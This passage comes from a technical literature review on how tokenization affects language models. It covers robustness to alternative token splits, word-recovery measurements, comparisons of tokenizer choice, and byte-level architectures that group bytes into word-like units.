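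The languages left out of the main comparison complicate the explanation further, since they show that a language can appear robust because its canonical split was already poor. Qwen's tokenizer cuts text in nine of the languages considered, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, almost into single characters. In Telugu, replacing the canonical split with single characters lowered Qwen's ARC accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.0%. The accuracy of Gemma, whose tokenizer keeps longer pieces in Telugu, fell from 44.8% to 36.0%.

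Finer splits also produce longer prompts, which might explain some of the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi tested splits within 5% of the canonical length and report that the losses largely persist, but their figures suggest otherwise for many languages. Splits up to 5% longer than the canonical one lowered scores by an average of about 2.8 points over 24 languages, while unrestricted random splits lowered the three models' scores by about 7 to 18 points on the same questions. With the length-restricted splits, Hungarian still lost 7.8 points, but English lost only 0.1 and French gained slightly. The difference isn't necessarily due to length, because a split of nearly the canonical length probably also changes fewer words.

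One proposed remedy is to fine-tune on several splits of the same text. Training Qwen3 8B on English questions, each in 30 versions that included many different splits, raised its average accuracy on random splits across all the languages from 71.8% to 74.8%. But its accuracy on canonical splits also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6% and the model was no less dependent on the canonical split.

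### Word recovery

In March 2026, a group of researchers proposed that models handle single-character input by rebuilding the canonical tokens internally, a process they call word recovery. To measure it, they decode the hidden state at every character into the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and keep the five highest-scoring tokens. Let P(ℓ) be the set of all tokens that appear in any of these lists at layer ℓ, and T the set of tokens in the canonical split of the prompt. The recovery score is

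R(ℓ) = (1 ÷ |T|) · Σ [t is in P(ℓ)], summed over all t in T

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the canonical split has 40 different tokens and 28 of them appear in the lists, the score is 0.7.

This score counts a word that appears at any position in the prompt, even an unrelated one. A stricter version, limited to the positions of the word's own characters, gave slightly lower scores and the same pattern across layers. But it still counts a word that appears after its second or third letter, where the model can only be predicting the remaining letters.

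A model that recovers more words can still lose more accuracy, which is evidence against word recovery as the explanation for robustness. In the researchers' results on ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 7B has a peak recovery score of 53.8% and loses 2.3 points with single characters. Llama 3.2 3B has a higher peak score, 69.9%, but loses 35.8 points. The researchers also note that models with similar recovery can differ greatly in robustness.

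The lens may underestimate recovery in Qwen. Qwen2.5 7B has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, and Oskin's earlier comparison showed that a word can be easy to find with one table and hard to find with the other. Llama 3.2 3B uses one table for both, and Lopardo, Harish and colleagues found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that shared tables resemble output tables more than they resemble separate input tables. However, the separate tables are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because recovery rose steadily with size across the Qwen models, some of which share a table and some of which don't.

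The timing of word recovery may matter more than its peak. Llama 3.2 3B recovers words in two stages, and words that appear only in the second may come too late for the remaining layers to use. In the Gemma family, the larger model recovers more words in its early layers and is also more robust. Early recovery may therefore help explain differences in robustness within a family, although larger models are better at most things and might be more robust for other reasons.

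The researchers also intervened on the hidden states. They removed the directions that correspond to the recovered words, and accuracy fell consistently. But there is a potential problem with the size of the change. For a hidden state h and a word vector w, the simplest form of the removal is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

which assumes that w has length 1. For a vector of any other length, the amount of w left in the state is

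h′ · w = (h · w) (1 − |w|²)

If w has length 0.5, three quarters of the word's component remains. If its length is above 1.4, the step reverses the component and makes it larger. Some training methods fix every embedding at length 1, including one in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), but otherwise the lengths can vary. *Traveling Words* (2023) measured an average length of 3.96 in a model with 768-dimensional embeddings. At that length, the formula would leave a component almost 15 times as large as the original, pointing the other way. Dividing the subtracted term by |w|² or first rescaling w to length 1 avoids the problem. Without one of these corrections, the drop in accuracy could come from a large disturbance to the hidden state rather than from the loss of the word.

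Their attention experiment doesn't depend on any word vector. They blocked only the attention between characters of the same canonical token, by setting those attention scores to minus infinity so that the weights became zero. Blocking this attention from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy substantially, while blocking it from a late layer onwards reduced accuracy much less. Part of the difference could arise because starting earlier also blocks it in more layers. But blocking it in only the first five layers still lowered the recovery score in every model they tested this way.

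In one example, they asked for the capital of France in single characters and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, with Rome at 17% and Berlin at 12%. The model still answered with a city, so it was not completely disabled. As written, the block also stops each letter from attending to itself, which may account for some of the damage. But the last position of the prompt could still attend to all six letters separately, and this was not enough to identify the country with any confidence. The model apparently had to pass information between the letters first.

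## Training the same model with different tokenizers

Zheng and colleagues took models trained on canonical splits and tested them on other splits. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers need to train models that differ only in their tokenizer. Strictly speaking, this is impossible, because at least two other things change with the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, which adds parameters. A model with longer tokens also trains on more text if researchers fix the number of training tokens, or for fewer steps if they fix the amount of text.

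Three recent projects accept some of this mixing and train many models. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 widely used tokenizers. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) tests whether measurements of a tokenizer alone can predict how well a model trained with it will perform. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) examines the results language by language. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) instead avoids most of the problem by comparing strings within a single model.

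| Study | Models | Held fixed | Changed along with the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altıntaş and colleagues | 14 models, about 1 billion parameters each without embeddings | Architecture, starting weights, data sources, about 100 billion training tokens | Vocabulary size (259 to about 256,000), so also embedding parameters; text read (100 to 477 GB) |
| Meister | Models with 46 tokenizers, 1.27 billion parameters each | Architecture, data, training settings, vocabulary of about 128,000 | Text read |
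| Meister and colleagues | 123 models with 54 tokenizers, mostly 1.27 billion parameters each | The same, with 9.2 billion training tokens in the main comparison | Text read, except in some retrained models |
| Lesci and colleagues | Several models of 57 to 850 million parameters, each analyzed separately | Everything, since both groups of strings are in the same model | Whether a string has its own row in the embedding and output tables |

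Models with different vocabulary sizes can differ greatly in their number of embedding parameters. The TokSuite models follow the design of Llama 3.2 1B, with vectors of 2,048 numbers and separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. Together the tables hold about 1 million parameters with the smallest vocabulary and about 1 billion with the largest, as many as the rest of the network. The two studies led by Meister avoid this difference by keeping vocabulary size nearly constant. Both use the same 24-layer design and publish their models in one collection, so they are not independent checks on each other.

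### A natural experiment at the edge of the vocabulary

Common strings are easier to predict, and tokenizers also keep them whole, so comparing "hello" with "appoggiatura" doesn't show how much splitting a string hurts prediction. Lesci and colleagues instead compared strings on either side of the point where byte-pair encoding stops adding tokens, usually a round number such as 32,000. This cutoff is arbitrary, and the last string added and the first left out are about equally common, but the model receives the former as one token and the latter as two.

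Lesci and colleagues ran the procedure past the stopping point to find out which strings would have come next. They then used a regression discontinuity design, a method from the social sciences for comparing cases on either side of an arbitrary threshold. For a string v, let Y(v) be the average log-probability that the model gives to its characters where they occur in text. They fitted

Y(v) = f(rank of v) + ψ · [v is in the vocabulary]

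to a window of 5,000 strings around the cut-off. Here f is a straight line that accounts for the gradual change from more common to less common strings, the bracket is 1 or 0, and ψ is the jump at the cut-off.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside it. This jump of 2.88 means the model gives a string nearly 18 times (e^2.88) as much probability when the string has its own token. The jump was nearly the same in models with 340 and 850 million parameters, at about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The probabilities of strings outside the vocabulary also varied much more from one context to another.

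Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would show no jump, because the probability of a piece of text doesn't depend on how it is split into tokens. An untrained model shows a large one. If it gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, a one-token string has probability 1/32,000 and a two-token string has probability (1/32,000)², a difference of about 10.4 in log-probability. Training removes most of this jump within the first 2,000 steps, but the jump then slowly grows again while the model improves in other respects. The jump was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000, perhaps because strings near that cut-off are more common, so their pieces appear more often in training.

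This is the cleanest evidence that splitting a string hurts a model's performance, but the harm is in predicting the string, which is closer to re-tokenization than to detokenization. A model might be bad at producing a word in two pieces and still assemble it well when reading. Researchers could use the same cut-off to measure reading by comparing how well the model predicts the text that follows each string, but Lesci and colleagues didn't do this.

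### What a model cannot learn and what it learns late

A tokenizer that lowers the probability a model assigns to text may still let the model eventually learn everything it needs. In *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024) reported that transformers failed to learn some simple patterns from single characters but learned them easily from tokens, which looked like a more serious problem.

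They generated artificial text from Markov sources, in which each character depends only on the last k characters. Their main example has two characters, 0 and 1, and each character differs from the one two places earlier with probability 0.8. Because 0 and 1 are equally common, a predictor that ignores the context needs 1 bit per character on average. Using the rule reduces this to 0.72 bits.

Transformers trained on single characters did no better than the predictor that ignores context, and changing the number of layers, the number of heads or the width didn't help. With a byte-pair vocabulary of 10 tokens, models up to 70 times smaller came close to the optimum.

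Oddly, the successful models also made little use of context. In a version with 20 tokens, the model gave almost the same probabilities for the next token whatever came before it. This can work because the tokens themselves contain the pattern. Suppose a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks of r characters and has a token for every possible chunk. A model that knows only how common each chunk is pays 1 bit for each of the first two characters, which depend on characters in the previous chunk, and 0.72 bits for each of the others:

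loss per character = [2 · 1 + (r − 2) · 0.72] ÷ r

The figure is 0.86 bits with chunks of four characters (a vocabulary of 16 tokens) and 0.79 bits with chunks of eight (256 tokens). The tokenizer has already combined characters within each chunk, so the model has little left to combine.

The main theorem makes this general. It assumes that any character can follow any other with probability at least δ, and that the test text is very long. For a budget of d tokens, there is then a tokenizer with which the best model that ignores context has a loss of at most

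optimal loss ÷ (1 − ε), where ε = log(1/δ) ÷ (0.99 · log d)

provided ε is below 1. The bound approaches the optimum as the vocabulary grows, but very slowly. For δ = 0.2, it takes about 58 million tokens to guarantee a loss within 10% of the optimum, so the theorem doesn't explain why 10 tokens did so well in the experiment. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a modified version of byte-pair encoding. They also construct a training text from which the ordinary version learns a bad vocabulary, one that leaves a fixed share of the tokens in new text as single characters.

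Later work undermines the claim that transformers can't learn such sources from characters. In *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024), Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues trained small transformers for longer, without a tokenizer. Models with two layers and one head per layer learned sources in which each character depends on the previous four. Models with three layers learned sources in which each character depends on the previous eight, the most the researchers tried. The paper also proves that three layers can represent the required computation for any number of previous characters, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough.

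These sources had randomly drawn probabilities, so the result doesn't show directly that more training would have solved the original example. A proof that suitable weights exist also doesn't show that training will find them. But the tokenization paper mentions an earlier finding that transformers learn the original kind of source from characters if their context window is small. The architecture can therefore represent the rule, and the models failed because training settled on the solution that ignores context and stayed there.

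There is one impossibility result, though it is narrow. Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026), in *Effective Context in Transformers*, consider a source with four symbols, a, b, c and d, written as the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. A model predicts each bit from the previous three, which in this example are 101. These could be the second half of one symbol followed by all of b, in which case the next bit starts a new symbol. Or they could be all of c followed by the first half of another symbol, in which case the next bit decides between c and d. The right probabilities may differ between the two cases, but the model must give the same ones in both, however much it is trained.

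Fesharaki and colleagues prove that splitting symbols in this way can never lower the best achievable loss for a window of the same span, and they give an exact formula for the excess loss, which has two parts. The first arises when a misaligned window cuts off some of the history, and it disappears once the window is longer than the source's memory. The second arises from not knowing where in a symbol the next bit falls. They suggest this explains why models that read bytes or characters perform worse. In ordinary English, however, spaces show where words begin and the context window covers thousands of characters, so a model can nearly always work out its position within a word, and the ambiguity should be tiny.

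For practical language models, the theory gives little reason to think that the choice of tokenizer makes any pattern in the text impossible to learn. It gives more reason to expect that some patterns take longer to learn from short tokens, or need a longer context window. Fesharaki and colleagues found that, on a source with a memory of 12 characters, models with larger vocabularies reached the optimal loss with fewer tokens of context.

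### Which tokenizers cope with altered text

Altıntaş and colleagues tested reliability. They wrote simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, chosen so that most of their 14 models would get them right. Native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might, in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. They typed Turkish on an English keyboard, wrote Chinese in Latin letters, and added the optional vowel marks to Farsi. Other changes included misspellings, grammatical mistakes, different word forms, scanning errors, LaTeX formulas and decorative Unicode letters. Together with sets of arithmetic and science questions, this made about 5,000 items. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

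drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on originals

The table shows six of the 14 tokenizers, each named after the model or project it comes from.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Accuracy on originals | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 80% | 22% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 86% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 87% | 26% |
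| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 88% | 26% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 85% | 27% |

TokenMonster's lead is surprising because its developers built its vocabulary from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that its consistency explains the lead. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a preceding space, whereas TokenMonster uses one token for both. Its algorithm also looks ahead before choosing where to split the text. The same word therefore reaches the model in fewer forms. This explanation remains a guess because TokenMonster differs from the other tokenizers in many ways.

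TokenMonster's lead also depends on how the score is calculated. The model loses less accuracy when the text changes, but it has the lowest accuracy on the original questions and doesn't end up more accurate on the altered ones. Multiplying the figures out gives accuracies on altered questions of about 63% for TokenMonster, 64% for Llama 3.2 and 67% for XGLM. These are approximate because the two averages weight the kinds of question differently.

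ByT5's result is easier to explain. A typo changes only one or two bytes, while in most tokenizers it can change how the whole word splits. When a space is misplaced in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days), Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into `gü`, `ns`, `ay`, `ısı`, and hardly any of these pieces would help recover the two words. ByT5's drop on English spelling and grammar mistakes was 4%, compared with 11% on average.

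XGLM's result comes mainly from decorative letters, where its drop was 11%, compared with an average of 53%. Its tokenizer converts these letters to plain ones before splitting the text into tokens, so the model never receives them as input and can't produce them as output.

Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of tokens a tokenizer splits words into and the size of the model's drop, although with 14 models they could have missed a moderate one. In Farsi, TokenMonster produces 7.74 tokens per word, ByT5 7.72 and Llama 3.2 only 1.94. When vowel marks were added to Farsi text, TokenMonster's drop was 21%, ByT5's 42% and Llama 3.2's 60%. ByT5's drop was twice TokenMonster's even though the two split Farsi words almost equally finely, so the number of pieces a model has to assemble can't be the whole explanation for its fragility.

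Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found the same pattern of robustness, so differences in the amount of training text are unlikely to be the cause. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size, which seems too strong. When they trained three sizes of model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average drop was 26% at 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% at 7 billion. Apart from TokenMonster, all the tokenizers fall between 22% and 27%, so increasing the model's size to 7 billion parameters helped about as much as switching from the worst of these tokenizers to the best.

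### More pieces, higher loss?

Accuracy on 40 questions and their variants is a coarse measure. Meister's experiments use bits per byte, the total prediction loss on a text divided by its length in bytes. This makes models with different tokenizers comparable, though imperfectly. She measured 14 properties of 29 tokenizers and correlated them with the models' losses.

Across tokenizers, the number of tokens per word had a correlation of 0.22 with loss on the 31 languages in the training data, too small to distinguish from chance. The best predictor was a measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, with a correlation of −0.80. But loss differs so much between languages that averaging across them can hide a smaller effect. When Meister compared tokenizers within each language, each standard deviation increase in tokens per word was associated with a loss 0.018 bits per byte higher,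 around 1.5% of the total.

In languages that neither the tokenizer nor the model had seen in training, the relationship reversed, and tokenizers that split text into more pieces gave lower losses. Meister's explanation is that a long token in an unfamiliar language tends to resemble something from a familiar one, so the model makes confident but wrong predictions. Single bytes leave the model uncertain, which adds less to the loss.

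The choice among reasonable tokenizers made little difference overall. The 20 best had losses on held-out text within 1% of each other. Differences between neighbouring tokenizers in the ranking were mostly smaller than the difference expected from retraining the same model from another random start. Models evidently adapt to many different ways of cutting the same text. All these vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens, so the results don't show whether the same is true of much smaller ones.

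Even the modest effect within languages may not come from splitting, because models whose tokenizers split less are also trained on more text. Meister and colleagues tried to correct for this in their larger study, using four estimates of how much the extra text helps. They found that the advantage of tokenizers that compress text better remained significant with only one of the four, and they suggest that some earlier findings in favour of compression may have had the same confound.

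That study found that tokenizer choice matters more for languages with less training data. In each of the 31 languages, Meister and colleagues found that the loss varied more across the 54 tokenizers than across random starts. The variation across tokenizers had a correlation of −0.52 with the language's share of the model's training data, or −0.69 when the three languages written without spaces between words were left out. Chinese is the main exception, with the sixth-largest share of the data and the largest variation. Many of the languages with little data also have their own scripts, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

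Giving such languages more of the vocabulary can raise their loss. Meister and colleagues tried this by changing the mix of text used to build the tokenizer while keeping the model's own training mix the same. In all five tokenizer designs they tested, giving 30 languages equal weight in the tokenizer's text raised the average loss of the 15 languages it should have helped. In a more extreme version, they gave the largest share of the tokenizer's text to Tamil, one of the two languages with the least data. Tamil's loss rose by 0.267 bits per byte, the most of any language, even though they trained the model longer so that it read the same amount of text. The rise was still 0.14 when they used enough data to avoid repeating any document.

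They suspect that the new Tamil tokens appear too rarely in training for the model to learn good embeddings for them. If so, splitting a word can help, because the model also learns the pieces from other words, whereas it learns a whole-word token only from that word's own occurrences. The drawback is that the model then has to assemble the word from its pieces. The English models of Lesci and colleagues had evidently seen enough examples for the whole token to be better, even for words whose tokens barely made it into the vocabulary. In Tamil, the harm from poorly learned embeddings may have outweighed the benefit of longer tokens.

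Such exchanges make it hard to judge a tokenizer without training a model. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tested most of the proposed measures on three sets of models in nine languages and found that none reliably predicted performance on tasks. Combining measures didn't help. Using nine measures taken separately in each language, Meister and colleagues could correctly predict 89% of the time which of two tokenizers would give the lower average loss. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Meister and colleagues predicted loss rather than performance on tasks.

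### Assembly across tokenizers

None of these studies measured detokenization. They compare models' inputs and outputs, so a higher loss could come from poor assembly, badly learned embeddings or less training text. A 2025 study by Dang and colleagues, which Altıntaş and colleagues cite, comes closest to measuring detokenization. It compared ByT5 with mT5, a related model that reads longer tokens, and found that ByT5 needs more layers to encode information about the forms of words. This is expected if assembling a word from bytes takes longer, but the study covers only one pair of models.

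The TokSuite models would allow a better test, since they are public and start from the same weights. Researchers could choose words that some of the 14 tokenizers keep whole and others split, then measure at what depth in each model the last token's state begins to predict the word's meaning. They could also block attention between a split word's pieces and measure how much the model's later predictions worsen.

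Some of Meister's tokenizers would also test claim (c), that assembly is necessary because of where the tokenizer puts its boundaries. They use SuperBPE, which allows tokens to extend across spaces, so a common name like "New York" can be a single token. If early layers combine tokens only because the tokenizer has split familiar units, they should do less combining in models trained with these tokenizers. If language always contains more units than a vocabulary can hold, early layers should do about as much combining, but on longer and rarer phrases.

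## Models that read bytes instead of tokens

Byte-level models have no tokenizer. They read text as the bytes computers store it in, one for each English letter or space and three for most Chinese characters, so a vocabulary of about 256 entries can represent any text. If models assemble words only because a tokenizer has split them, byte-level models should have no mechanism for assembling them. Testing this prediction also tests claim (c).

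A byte model that didn't assemble words would strongly support claim (c). One that did would rule out the tokenizer's particular boundaries as the cause of word assembly, but not the small size of the input units, because removing the tokenizer makes those units smaller. "Northeastern" enters a byte model as twelve bytes, compared with four tokens in Llama 2.

### Models that group their bytes

The simplest design is a flat transformer, which keeps every byte as a separate position in every layer. This takes a lot of compute, because the sequence is four or five times as long as it would be in tokens. Many recent designs therefore group the bytes. A small encoder reads the bytes and passes one vector per group to a much larger main network, and a small decoder turns that network's outputs back into bytes.

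Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, start a new group wherever the next byte is hard to predict. A separate byte model with 100 million parameters gives each possible byte v a probability p(v), and the uncertainty at position i is the entropy

H(i) = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over all possible bytes v

A new group begins where H(i) exceeds a threshold, which the designers set to get the average group size they want. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" forms one group, and the rest of the name, including the spaces, forms another. Groups therefore needn't match words. A group can start at a word's second letter and run across several words if the first letter makes the rest of the name easy to predict.

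Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let the model learn its own boundaries. Their H-Net compares the encoder's states at neighbouring bytes:

boundary(t) = ½ · (1 − cosine similarity of q(t) and k(t − 1))

where q(t) and k(t − 1) are learned linear transformations of the two states. A new group starts where this value is at least 0.5. An extra term in the training loss pushes the average group towards a chosen size, but nothing tells the model where to cut.

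H-Net put most of its boundaries at spaces. Its groups averaged 4.8 bytes, below the target of six and close to the 4.6-byte average of GPT-2's tokens. The main network receives the encoder's state at the boundary byte. When that byte is a space, the state can reflect both the whole preceding word and the fact that the word has ended. A tokenized model usually lacks the information that a word has ended when it processes the word's last token.

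In a version with two rounds of grouping, the first round cut the text at spaces and after the first few letters of words, and the second joined some words into larger units like "the backbone" and "such as". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a passage, the model still often cut between words. The researchers based these observations on a few example passages and did not count how often the cuts matched word boundaries.

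They also compared several designs with the same training text and about the same computation per byte:

| What the main network processes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Single bytes (flat transformer) | 0.859 |
| Fixed groups of six bytes | 0.780 |
| Groups cut at spaces | 0.755 |
| Learned groups, one round | 0.755 |
| Learned groups, two rounds | 0.743 |
| GPT-2 tokens (ordinary transformer) | 0.756 |

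Splitting text into arbitrary groups of six bytes closed about three quarters of the performance gap between reading single bytes and using one round of learned groups. Much of this gain probably came from model size, because with the same computation the single-byte model could have only 210 million parameters, while the models that grouped bytes had 680 to 870 million. Sensible boundaries helped further, but one round of learned boundaries did no better than splitting at spaces.

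Pagnoni and colleagues found that a lookup table can replace part of the encoder's computation. For each byte, they took the strings of three to eight bytes ending there, looked up a learned vector for each string, and added these vectors to the byte's embedding. The table is a hash table, so unrelated strings can share a vector. With one encoder layer and nine decoder layers, adding the table lowered the loss from 0.850 to 0.822 bits per byte. With five of each, it made almost no difference (0.843 without the table and 0.844 with it). This would make sense if the extra encoder layers were combining neighbouring bytes, since the table already does that, much as the Engram tables combine neighbouring tokens in tokenized models.

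These designs force a model to group its input, so they can show which groups are useful but not whether a model would form groups without this constraint. Flat models, which have no built-in grouping, are better for testing that.

### Word units in flat models

The earliest relevant evidence comes from recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks carry a single state forward as they read, in this case one character at a time. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained them on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with all spaces removed. They then trained a simple probe to tell nouns from verbs by the network's state after a word's last letter, using only 20 words as examples and choosing nouns and verbs with the same endings. The probe was right 89% of the time in German and 95% in Italian. With states from a network that had only learned to reproduce the spelling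 of isolated words, it scored 65% and 83%. This supports claim (a), that whole-word representations exist, for a model that reads characters without tokens or spaces.

The networks also tracked where words end. In English, a single unit separated word ends from other positions with an F1 score of 87.7, compared with 93.0 for the whole state. In one example, the Italian unit did not respond at the word boundaries inside the fixed phrases "in seguito a" (following) and "Sommo Pontefice" (the Pope). The German unit often missed the boundary inside "Los Angeles" but split compounds such as "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into their parts.

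The boundary unit is weaker evidence of assembly than the noun and verb probe, because a unit that only tracked how hard the next character is to predict would behave in much the same way. Prediction is hardest where a new linguistic unit begins.

Evidence about transformers comes from ByT5, the flat byte model that needed more layers than its tokenized counterpart to encode the forms of words. *MrT5* (Kallini, Murty and colleagues, 2024) added a gate to ByT5's encoder that learns which positions to delete. Later layers and the decoder can't use the deleted positions, so any information they need must already have moved to the remaining ones. After a few thousand steps of further training, the model could delete about half the bytes after the third layer with little loss. Deleting them after the first or second layer caused a greater loss, so the early layers evidently gather information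 from neighbouring bytes.

On a test that requires answers taken from a passage, the shortened model deleted 47% of the passage but still gave exactly the right answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.9% for ByT5. The remaining states must therefore contain enough information to reproduce most of the deleted letters, perhaps with the help of what the model knows about the words. But the further training rewarded the model for deleting bytes, so the result shows that a flat model easily learns to merge bytes early. ByT5 may not have done so before that training.

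### Copying words in a flat byte model

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, looked for such merging in flat models without adding a gate. They trained models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters and compared them with subword models, which read ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. In both kinds, every fourth layer uses ordinary attention and the rest use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of the text. The 1-billion-parameter model, which they studied most closely, has 28 layers, so seven use ordinary attention.

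They prompted the model to copy a string, included the copy in the prompt, and recorded where each byte of the copy attended in the original. In the intermediate layers, attention gathered at a few positions near the ends of words, and several successive bytes of the copy attended to the same position, even when the string contained no spaces. If the model had been copying one byte at a time, it would have attended to a different byte at each step. Llama 2's concept induction heads similarly attend to the ends of words.

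The test material makes this result hard to interpret. It consisted of ten six-word phrases, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", in which every word had five letters. Wang and colleagues had also given their byte models a hash table like the one in the Byte Latent Transformer, with vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. At the "t" of "quiet", the last five bytes are the whole word, so the model had a vector for "quiet" before its first layer, although many strings had to share the 32,768 entries for each length. Each DeltaNet layer also mixes local information by directly combining the last 16 bytes, compared with four tokens in the subword models.

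The table supplies a vector for "uietb" as well as for "quiet", so the model must still have learned which positions to use. But much of the joining of letters may happen in the table. Testing words of different lengths would show whether the attention follows words or five-byte strings, and testing a model without the table would show whether the layers can join the letters themselves.

### Running layers on pooled bytes

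Attention patterns don't show whether later layers can work with larger units, so Wang and colleagues forced them to. They used the 200-million-parameter byte model to find the bytes that are hardest to predict and started a new span at each, choosing the threshold so that spans averaged four bytes. For a chosen block of layers, they then replaced the states in each span j with their mean,

z(j) = mean of state(i) over all bytes i in span j

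and ran the block on this shorter sequence. Afterwards they added the change in z(j) to the original byte states:

new state(i) = state(i) + change in z(j), where j is the last span that is complete at byte i

With no retraining, the model's scores on text and image tasks stayed close to normal when the block covered layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the model. Blocks that began early did more damage, and performance began to recover only for blocks starting at around layer 17. The same procedure harmed the subword model for almost every block.

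The contrast with the subword model is weak evidence, because each model had to average four of its own units. The byte model averaged four bytes, slightly less than an average token, while the subword model averaged about 18 bytes, or three to four words. Averaging the same amount of text in both would be a fairer comparison.

Training may also have prepared the byte model for the test. During the first 30% of training, each position received the average of four consecutive byte embeddings, and the model predicted the next four bytes as an unordered group. All its layers were therefore trained on positions that stand for four bytes, unlike those of the subword model. The remaining 70% of training used single bytes and may have undone this preparation. Wang and colleagues trained models without the merging phase or the hash table, but they compared only the models' losses, not their attention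 or tolerance of pooling.

Layers 21 to 27 might also tolerate pooling because they contribute little. Skipping them would test this. Lad and colleagues found that tokenized models often lose little accuracy when a single layer is missing.

Tokenized models assemble words mostly in their early layers. If the byte model did the same, pooling should have become harmless long before layer 21. The byte model may need separate bytes until later layers, or averaging may be the wrong way to pool. If the state at the last byte of a span holds most of the information about a word, averaging over four bytes gives that state only a quarter of the weight. Repeating the experiment with the last state instead of the mean would help decide between these explanations.

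### Access to letters, and its price

Byte models have a clear advantage when a task concerns spelling. CUTE is a benchmark of simple manipulations, such as spelling a word or swapping two of its letters. The 1-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.56% on it and the subword model 76.44%. Even the largest subword model, with 3 billion parameters, scored only 80.83%, well below the 99.19% of the smallest byte model. The results for individual tasks at 1 billion parameters show where the difference arises:

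| Task | Subword, real words | Subword, random strings | Byte, real words | Byte, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 68.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Insert a letter | 23.2% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 32.2% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Swap two letters | 9.6% | 73.1% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Replace a letter | 25.3% | 89.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The subword model can carry out these operations, since it does well on random strings, which a tokenizer has to split into short pieces. It fails on real words, which are more often single tokens, so the input doesn't contain their separate letters. When swapping whole words in a sentence, the two models score almost the same, at 97.5% and 98.0%.

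Scores this high depend on training for the task. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned both models on problems like those in CUTE. Without such fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.1%, and a tokenized model that Pagnoni and colleagues trained on the same data scored 27.5%. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) varied the share of CUTE problems in the data used for further training. Their 24-layer flat byte model scored 97.5% when all of that data was CUTE problems and 55.8% when 1% was. The subword model scored 46.4% and 33.1% in the same two conditions.

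Edman and Fraser also trained byte models in which some layers processed only one position per word. The version most like the Byte Latent Transformer, with 18 of its 24 layers working this way, scored 17.8% with the mixed data, below the subword model. In smaller models with 12 layers, they varied attention and the MLPs separately. When ten of the layers kept attention over bytes but applied their MLPs only once per word, the model scored 64.0% after training on CUTE alone. With attention over words and MLPs over bytes, it scored 1.4%. Letters seem to remain usable as long as attention can reach them at their own positions. A flat byte model can therefore build word representations and still have the spelling available.

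Byte models need more computation than subword models. In Edman and Fraser's larger experiment, the subword model trained 3.2 times as fast as the flat byte model and generated text 3.6 times as fast. Wang and colleagues found that byte models had a lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but that subword models always did better when both had the same training compute. The extra computation also seems to explain most of the byte models' advantage at equal size. When Wang and colleagues ran a subword model's layers four times, it closed most of the gap in loss and did better than the byte models at answering questions. This agrees with the theory of tokenization, in which short units make learning slower or more computationally demanding but rarely impossible.

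### Small units or bad cuts?

The byte models are evidence against the simple form of claim (c). Models with no tokenizer still form units of several bytes, and these often coincide with words or fixed phrases. No single experiment establishes this securely. Hahn and Baroni's networks had no built-in grouping but weren't transformers, Kallini and colleagues trained their model to merge bytes, and Wang and colleagues' models began with a table of short strings. But the three studies have different weaknesses, and their results agree.

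The distribution of losses in Wang and colleagues' models may explain why different methods arrive at similar units. In the byte model, 23% of bytes have a loss below 0.001 bits, while 7% have a loss above four bits, mostly near the start of a new unit. The Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net have almost the same distribution, so it probably reflects the text more than any one design. When Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses within the tokens of an ordinary tokenizer, the result closely matched the losses of the subword model. Averaging over every four bytes matched less well. Tokenizers choose their tokens by counting, but many token boundaries evidently fall where the text becomes hard to predict, and byte models tend to place their boundaries there too.

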